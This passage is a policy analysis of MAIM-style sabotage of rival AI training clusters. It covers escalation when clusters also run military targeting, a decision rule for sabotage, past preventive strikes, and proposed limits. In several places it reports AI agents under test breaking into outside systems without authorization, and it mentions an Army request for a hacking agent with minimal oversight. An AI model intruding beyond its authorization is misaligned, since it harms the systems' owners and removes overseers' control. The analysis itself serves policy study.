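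An enemy fighting a conventional war would have good reason to attack U.S. early-warning satellites, because more of its conventional missiles would then get through. But the attack would also deprive Washington of some of its warning of a nuclear strike. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an incidental attack. He thinks the danger is growing, partly because the United States saved money after the Cold War by cutting spare capacity from its nuclear command system.

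Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The victim might fear that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and prepare to use them, which strategists call crisis instability. It might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. The third way involves a "damage-limitation window". American war plans include destroying enemy nuclear missiles before they can reach the United States, which requires very good intelligence. A president who was losing that intelligence might feel pressed to act while some of it remained, even if no nuclear attack seemed imminent. Acton doubts that such an operation could work against Russia or China, but thinks political leaders may not realize this.

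Hacking adds to the confusion because the victim may mistake code that only collects intelligence for code meant to destroy.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, think these fears are exaggerated. They reject the logic that a state must use its weapons or lose them, and point out that states have often used dual-capable systems in war without moving toward nuclear war. Their view is supported by an attack in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar at Armavir that watches for nuclear missiles. Russia did not escalate, although American officials were worried enough to raise the attack with Kyiv. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow, and it might have reacted differently to American drones.

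An AI cluster that supports targeting is not a nuclear command system, and losing it would not disarm a country. Misinterpreted warning could still happen, but the country would mistake the sabotage for the start of an invasion or a conventional first strike instead of a nuclear attack. The damage-limitation window applies only if the cluster helps to find truck-mounted nuclear missiles. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for launchers, but it is not publicly known whether frontier models do this.

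### A crisis nobody wants

Suppose an American laboratory has a cluster of 100,000 chips. It trains its next model on 95,000 of them and runs a targeting service for the Pacific fleet on the other 5,000. Training and targeting share one storage system and one program that assigns jobs to chips.

Chinese intelligence officers conclude that the next model could start an intelligence recursion. Their hackers alter the shared program so that a few chips in every large job return slightly wrong results, and they expect the laboratory to lose two months looking for the fault. The military targeting service runs on the same machines, though they believe it is separate. It starts to deliver its lists late and then to label fishing boats as landing craft.

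The Chinese navy is exercising near Taiwan that week, and American officers see their surveillance picture of the strait failing just as Chinese ships put to sea. Two days later, engineers find foreign code in the shared program. The code fits both an attempt to slow the laboratory down and an attempt to blind the fleet before an invasion. Commanders plan for an invasion because it would be far more urgent.

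Washington moves bombers to other airfields, sends submarines to sea and disables the servers that the hackers used. It regards all of this as defensive, but Beijing sees an attack on its networks and American forces moving into position. Acton and colleagues warn of the same mistake with nuclear forces, where a state that disperses its missiles to protect them can look as if it is preparing to fire them.

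To explain what its hackers were trying to do, Beijing would have to admit to the sabotage. Washington might not believe the explanation, because a government about to invade would give the same one.

The crisis could still end peacefully. The fleet's officers will be much less alarmed if they can switch to a copy of the service at another site within an hour, and they also have older ways of following ships. The Chinese navy might finish its exercise and go home. War is not the most likely outcome, but the saboteurs took a risk without knowing how large it was, because they misjudged what the cluster was for and could not control what else happened that week.

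### Blaming the wrong attacker

In this example China sabotaged the cluster, but a government could also blame a rival that had done nothing. In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside organizations' systems without authorization. A foreign victim could mistake such an intrusion for a state attack, because the victim would trace it to a leading laboratory that also supplies its rival's army.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a similar problem. Participants acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend an American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded.

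Hackers can plant false evidence too. When an attack disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, some of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could similarly sabotage one's AI cluster and frame the other.

A policy of sabotage makes these mistakes more likely. Large training runs and cloud services often fail for ordinary reasons, but once governments have announced that they will sabotage dangerous projects, an engineer who can't explain a failure will readily suspect one of them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that anonymous sabotage can still deter. In a military crisis, though, officers who can't identify the saboteur will probably suspect the country they already expect to fight.

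### When sabotage is worth the risk

A government that is considering sabotage has to compare the danger of leaving a project alone with the danger of interfering. Sabotage pays when

*q* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *W*

Here *q* is the chance that the project is a real bid for superintelligence, *L* is the rival's loss if the bid succeeds, *c* is what the rival gives up by acting, *r* is the chance that acting starts a war, and *W* is the loss from that war. The term *c* includes hacking tools that the rival can use only once.

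For illustration, let *L* be 100, *c* be 5 and *W* be 200, so that a war would be twice as bad as a rival's success. If there is a 30% chance that the project is a real bid for superintelligence, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 30. Sabotage with a 5% chance of war has an expected loss of 5 + 10 = 15, so it is the better choice. If the chance of war is 20%, the expected loss from sabotage rises to 5 + 40 = 45, and leaving the project alone is better. The two options have equal expected losses when the chance of war is 12.5%.

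| Case | *q* | *r* | *q* × *L* | *c* + *r* × *W* | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster with no military work | 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Same cluster, also supporting targeting | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 45 | No |
| Shared cluster, strong evidence of a bid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 | 45 | Yes |
| Shared cluster, strong evidence, only missiles would work | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90 | 105 | No |

Nobody knows the right value of *r*. Delaney guesses that the United States would refuse to back down in 40% of cases. A government can refuse to back down without going to war, so this guess doesn't estimate *r* directly, but it suggests that a 20% chance of war is not absurd.

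The rule overstates the benefit of sabotage by assuming that it removes the whole danger, when most sabotage only causes delay. If sabotage averted half of the expected loss, the benefit in the first row would fall from 30 to 15, which equals the loss from acting.

The result depends most on how bad a rival's success would be compared with a war. Wildeford and Delaney list the claim that China would rather risk war than let a rival succeed as one of the four steps in the argument for MAIM. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 100, a project with a 30% chance of being a bid would have an expected loss of 300. Sabotage would then be the better choice even if war were certain, with a loss of 205. Nothing an army did with the cluster would deter a government that believed this. Neither government has said publicly how it weighs a rival's success against a war.

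### Military work as a shield

Military work in a cluster barely changes *q*, because such work is now so common among leading laboratories. But tampering with a cluster that an army is using is more likely to start a war. In the second row of the table, the rival holds back even though the project is just as dangerous as before.

A government could move some targeting work into its largest training cluster, whether or not the army needed the chips, to make its rival worry about the consequences of sabotage. Acton and colleagues describe a similar motive in nuclear strategy. China may not want to separate its nuclear forces from its conventional ones, because mixing them helps deter American attacks on the conventional forces.

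This weakens MAIM, which depends on a credible threat of sabotage. Military use protects the infrastructure less as evidence of a bid accumulates, and in the third row the rival acts after all. But if the rival waits until its confidence rises from 30% to 90%, quiet methods may no longer work, because it may have lost access to the laboratory's networks or the model may be nearly finished. If only missiles would work and they carried a 50% chance of war, the rival would again do better to hold back, despite being almost sure of the danger.

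Once the two countries are at war, the same arrangement makes the cluster a more attractive target. They are already suffering much of the harm of war, and destroying the cluster now also weakens the enemy's army. Suppose that this military gain is worth 10 to the attacker and that the attack's direct drawbacks amount to 5. The attack is then worthwhile even if there is no chance that the project is a bid for superintelligence, provided that attacking adds less than a 2.5% chance of a much worse war, such as a nuclear one, that would do the attacker a further 200 in harm. An attacker who also feared the project would benefit from setting it back too. The laboratory's military work would also make the strike easier to defend legally.

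### Building away from cities

The advice to build data centers away from cities, so that fewer people die in an attack, suits training clusters because they do not need to be near customers. If a remote cluster has its own power plant, an attacker can also cut its electricity without blacking out a hospital.

Fewer deaths should mean less public pressure to retaliate. Suppose moving the shared cluster to a desert lowered the chance of war from 20% to 10%. The expected loss from sabotage would then be 5 + 20 = 25, less than the 30 expected without it, so sabotage would again be worthwhile. Supporters of MAIM would welcome this. But it gives the government that owns the cluster a reason to build near a city, or at least not to hurry elsewhere, because a remote site meant to make sabotage less dangerous also makes it more likely.

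Even a remote data center would be expensive to lose. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of an AI data center at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including the chips. A president might find it hard not to respond to a sudden loss that large, even if the only casualties were a few guards. If the site also ran a targeting service, generals would ask for a response too.

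### What followed earlier attacks

States have attacked one another's dangerous projects before, and the victims did not always retaliate.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had almost finished building near Baghdad. Iraq did not retaliate, as it was at war with Iran and could not easily fight Israel too. The missiles it fired at Israel in 1991 were part of the Gulf War. But after the raid Iraq built a secret bomb program with many more scientists, and some historians think the raid made Saddam Hussein try harder to get a bomb.

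Syria did not retaliate either when Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar in September 2007. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared away the ruins. The silence helped avoid a war, because President Bashar al-Assad did not have to explain to his public why he had done nothing. An American AI company could not hide such a loss, since its staff, customers and investors would notice. Silence would also defeat part of the purpose of MAIM, which depends on other states learning that dangerous projects get sabotaged.

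Iran did retaliate in 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and military commanders on June 13. It fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. After American bombers joined the attack on June 22, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It gave warning beforehand, nobody died, and a ceasefire followed the next day. This is good evidence that a state can choose a limited reply, but the ceasefire lasted only until the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

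Covert sabotage has also drawn retaliation. After Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks' websites, and many analysts thought the attacks were a response to the sabotage.

Several of the data center strikes of 2026 were retaliation, and none were preventive attacks. The Times of Israel describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in March as a response to the American and Israeli bombing. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain and gave the killing of Iranians as their reason, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* notes that American or Israeli forces reportedly struck a data center in Tehran in March, but it is unclear whether they were responding to the Gulf strikes. Ukraine did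 retaliate in kind in October, when it attacked Russian data centers in response to Russian attacks on its own.

Iran's strikes on Amazon sites may be the closest case to an attack on an entangled AI facility. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, and the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Even if they did, the United States was already at war with Iran, so it did not have to judge whether the strikes signaled a coming war.

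These cases are weak evidence of what China or the United States would do. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while Israel is widely believed to have them and the United States has thousands. States also tend to attack projects whose owners cannot hit back hard, so most of the recorded attacks looked fairly safe beforehand. Even so, one of them drew retaliatory missile fire within hours.

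### The critics and the defenders' reply

RAND's Michael Mazarr and two colleagues argued that MAIM would leave each country watching the other's AI projects in constant fear, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr shares other critics' doubts about intelligence gathering and red lines. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could stop the attack.

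Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that a preventive war over AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent someone else's. A plausible reason is that a state with such AI would have less to fear from retaliation. If they are right, the follower's clusters are in more danger than the leader's, and MAIM mainly addresses the less likely case, in which the follower attacks the leader.

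*Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks of a race, each of which could cause at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. It considers such a war especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Supporters of racing treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does. But if being the only one to race invites an attack, a country may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. The paper therefore allows for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation, so its warning about preventive war is not an argument against every version of MAIM.

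Hendrycks and Khoja usually reply that the race creates such fears with or without MAIM, and they are probably right. Their trust in limited sabotage as a warning is harder to defend when an army uses the target. In the crisis near Taiwan, the attackers chose one of the mildest steps on the escalation ladder, and the victim still had reason to prepare for war. The ladder works only if both sides agree on which step they are on, and they may disagree if an attack that does little harm to a laboratory badly weakens a fleet that shares its chips.

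Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own AI industry harder to disrupt and keeps the ability to retaliate. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience. Under the decision rule, resilience reduces the benefit of sabotage and assured retaliation increases the harm the attacker should expect, so an attack would be worthwhile less often. That would also protect a real bid for superintelligence.

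Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country complete control. On that view, *L* is modest and leaving a suspicious cluster alone is sensible. But if a recursion can produce a permanent lead within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, leaving it alone would protect the project they most want to stop.

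## Which limits would let states arm with AI without provoking sabotage?

Governments can also act before anyone has to choose between attacking a suspicious computing cluster and ignoring it. They could keep military computing separate from frontier AI training, agree on which AI research is off limits, require a person to approve the most dangerous attacks, and set up ways for officials to talk quickly when a drone or an AI agent does something unintended.

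MAIM requires that rivals can detect a dangerous project, tell it apart from AI they would tolerate, have a credible way to stop it, and do so without causing a wider war. The table gives this reference's own assessment of how each limit would affect those conditions.

| Limit | What it requires | Who pays | What it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate military sites | Buildings, power and networks that serve only the army's finished models | Armies, mostly in idle chips | Believable means; avoiding a wider war |
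| No military say in training | Contract terms that a government is willing to publish | Armies, in lost influence | Distinction |
| A line at automated AI research | A shared definition and some way to check it | Laboratories, above all in the leading country | Detection; distinction |
| Human approval for escalatory and nuclear attacks | Agreement on which attacks count | Armies, in speed | Avoiding a wider war |
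| Hotlines and rules for drone encounters | Officers on call, advance notices, regular meetings | Almost nobody | Avoiding a wider war |

### Separate sites for the army's models

With physical separation, an army would run finished models in buildings with their own power, storage and scheduling software, while laboratories would train new general models elsewhere and copy the finished weights to the military site. A rival could then tamper with the training cluster without disabling the models a fleet relies on, so sabotage would be less likely to start a war and threats of it would be more credible.

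The main expense of a separate site is idle chips. Suppose a targeting service uses 2,000 chips on an ordinary day and 5,000 in a crisis. On a shared cluster, the laboratory can train on the other 3,000 until the service needs them. A separate site has to own all 5,000. Three thousand H100 chips need about 4 megawatts, which at $50 billion per gigawatt comes to roughly $200 million. That equals the ceiling on each laboratory's 2025 Pentagon award but is a small part of the American defense budget.

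Speed may matter more to the Pentagon than money. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 order demanding "any lawful use" clauses also called for the department to have new models within 30 days of public release. A separate site could meet that deadline, because a model is a set of files that can be copied there, but only if the site had chips recent enough to run the newest models well and officials who could approve each version quickly.

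Separation is most likely to break down in a war. An army short of computing power would want chips from the nearest training cluster, and the Defense Production Act might let Washington take them. Military work would then return to the cluster just when a rival was most likely to misread an attack on the cluster. The army could use commercial cloud sites instead, but that would put targeting software alongside banks' systems, and under the law of armed conflict states should avoid such mixing where they can.

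A public list of military sites would also help an enemy choose targets. A government could instead declare that certain named training clusters do no military work, without disclosing where the army's models run. Outsiders currently have few ways to check such a declaration, and even a true one would not rule out a bid for superintelligence.

### Keeping armies out of training decisions

Under organizational separation, a contract could let an army buy and adapt finished models but give it no say in what the next general model learns or when the laboratory trains it. No known American contract gives the Pentagon that say, so it would give up little under this rule today. Publishing the clause would reveal no targets or tactics, and it would give foreign analysts better evidence of who controls the work than knowing only that a contract exists.

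Separating staff is harder than separating contracts. Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the National Security Agency, and a strict rule would have to specify whether they could return to training models afterward. A president could also override the clause in an emergency, so a rival should treat it as evidence of what the government is doing now and keep watching for a change in policy.

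### A declared line at automated AI research

To separate tolerable from prohibited AI, governments would have to state both that running and adapting finished models for an army is acceptable and that an intelligence recursion is not. Armies would keep their drones and planning software, and intelligence officers would know what to look for.

The recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja describe is fully automated, but laboratories will pass through many intermediate stages first, so a usable limit has to specify how much automation is too much. It could require a named human researcher to approve every experiment. But if 10,000 automated researchers each proposed one experiment a day, ten reviewers working eight hours would have about 29 seconds for each, slightly more than Israeli officers reportedly spent on some of Lavender's targets. A cap on the chips that automated researchers may use for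 their own experiments would be harder to reduce to a formality, though inspectors who can count chips still cannot easily tell whether the experiments running on them belong to humans or AIs.

A precise limit encourages states to work just below it. The naval treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the signatories soon built cruisers of almost exactly that size. Several Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded the limit. The treaty still prevented a race to build much larger cruisers, so building up to the limit was tolerable. Working just below an AI limit would be less tolerable if a laboratory could go from permitted work to a permanent lead in only weeks.

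The line therefore has to leave a rival enough time to act. Suppose a laboratory would need six months to get from the line to a decisive advantage, and a rival would need two months to notice, one to decide and two to do enough damage. The rival would then have a month to spare. If the laboratory had prepared everything it could below the line and needed only three more months, the rival would be two months late. Drawing the line earlier restores the margin, but it also covers more of the ordinary training that produces better military models. MIRI's proposal to draw the line at advanced chips leaves a rival the most time, but it also forbids the most.

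The leading country would give up the most, because its laboratories would reach the limit first and its rival could use the delay to catch up. The rival, for its part, would have to tolerate a large American lead in permitted military AI and stop treating the gap itself as a reason for sabotage.

American officials make that harder to ask of Beijing. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump saying "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is the administration's term for AI) and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, saying "We must stay ahead." On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centers. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to widen its lead in AI.

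Neither government's account of the talks mentions a red line at automated AI research. The American pressure for limits comes from outside the talks. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, he urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban would give MAIM a much clearer red line than Wang's appeal, but Ansari's party does not control the White House.

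### A person behind nuclear and escalatory attacks

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described it as the first such agreement between the two countries and said it followed months of reported resistance. The agreement required little change from either side, since neither is known to have planned to let software launch its missiles. It also doesn't cover software that informs the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still decide, but largely on the basis of the system's assessment.

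Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to Bessent. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as telling CNBC the next day that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Only the first rule would cover a drone that keeps tracking a tank after losing its radio link.

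The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is also thinner than for the Lima one, which the White House included in its written account of the 2024 meeting. VOA reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the new agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is vaguer and does not mention weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a human must do.

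A rule based on territory would be easier to apply. In peacetime, an automated defense could shoot down a drone that had crossed the border, but a person would have to approve any attack on a target across it. That would stop a flash war at the first reprisal. Armies would lose some speed and would want to drop the rule once a war had started.

Speed makes commanders reluctant to accept limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. He fears that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks governments lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war, and should work them out in advance.

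The most awkward question for MAIM is whether an AI agent that disables a rival's data center is taking a major military action, which Bessent's words leave unclear. If it is, a person would have to approve the sabotage, which would also help keep it limited. But the US Army has requested a hacking agent that operates with "minimal human oversight," which suggests that such approval might not be required.

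American law does not yet reflect the presidents' statement. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, one meant to preserve human accountability in AI-assisted warfare and the other to protect soldiers' own skills. Neither had passed by late November, and the Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Many governments want a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human input. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. Before the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, an expert group finished a report listing "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's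 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries at the conference agreed on November 21 to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding limits. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably.

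The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block the rest. At least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel were expected to oppose them. Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Supporters of binding rules could go outside the UN process, as countries did with the antipersonnel landmine treaty, but the United States never joined that treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main producers of such weapons would do little to prevent a flash war between them.

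The failure in Geneva matters a great deal for civilians but less for MAIM, because a weapons treaty would not touch frontier training. The part that bears on MAIM is human approval for attacks that could start a war, which the United States and China could settle between themselves.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Their main forum for this is the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House announced after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Its next meeting is due by November. The White House also announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

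The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

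He had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The presidents did discuss AI there, and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. News reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned November meeting took place separately from the presidents' talks. If Bessent is right, military AI is on the presidents' agenda. None of the aims he listed for the dialogue was specifically military, though one of them, keeping human judgment in command, could easily include weapons.

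Analysts who spoke to VOA before the summit mostly expected the channel to deal with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to computers in the other country. In 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected that threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

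The threshold matters because an early warning is more believable than a later explanation. If Washington tells Beijing that an American laboratory has lost track of some agents before anyone in China finds them, Beijing has a reason to believe that the intrusion was an accident. The same message looks like an excuse once Chinese officers have traced the agents to a laboratory that supplies the Pentagon. Under Chan's threshold, a quiet intrusion into a Chinese military contractor might go unreported because it had done no visible harm, even though officers would mistake this kind of intrusion for an attack more readily than any other.

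The channel would help much less with deliberate sabotage, since a government that had secretly spoiled a training run would have to lie or admit it. A hotline also helps only if officials answer it. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

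Triolo thinks an incident channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information it carries. Its staff should start with routine cases so that they know one another before a crisis.

### Rules for drones, on the model of 1972

The Incidents at Sea agreement shows how rivals can make encounters safer without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972, after their ships and aircraft had spent years harassing and sometimes colliding with one another. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side had to warn of dangerous activities on the high seas, and officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. Both navies could accept the agreement partly because it did not limit the size of either fleet.

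Since 2014, the United States and China have had voluntary rules for encounters between their military ships and aircraft. A drone has no captain to read a signal, so rules for drones would have to bind their operators. Each side could promise to identify its own stray drones quickly, to give notice of large drone exercises, and to keep armed drones away from early-warning radars and bomber bases. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later after talks. That was soon enough for one unarmed drone in peacetime, but an incident involving a swarm near Taiwan would have to be resolved much faster.

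Notices of exercises would give the other side some intelligence, and a government could falsely claim that a spying drone was lost, but these drawbacks are small. The rules would make it easier to recognize an accident, though they would not stop a planned surprise like Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers.

### What the White House will accept

VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He has also spoken of "joint guardrails" with China, and Frudd reports that he is open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Human approval, incident calls and drone rules meet that condition because they don't slow any lab. Separate military sites would cost money and be somewhat less convenient. A limit on automated AI research is meant to slow development, but it would also do the most to help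 a rival tell military AI from a bid for superintelligence.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop. The presidents' next meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

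The most promising way to set a limit may be to start from a principle both presidents already endorse, that humans should stay involved in military action. Bessent insisted that this principle has "nothing to do with competition". Governments could extend it to AI research by requiring that people, rather than AI systems, decide how to build the next general model. Washington could present the rule as a form of human control, not as a way to slow research. The rule would still slow laboratories if it required real review, and it would not reassure Beijing if reviewers had only 29 seconds for each experiment.
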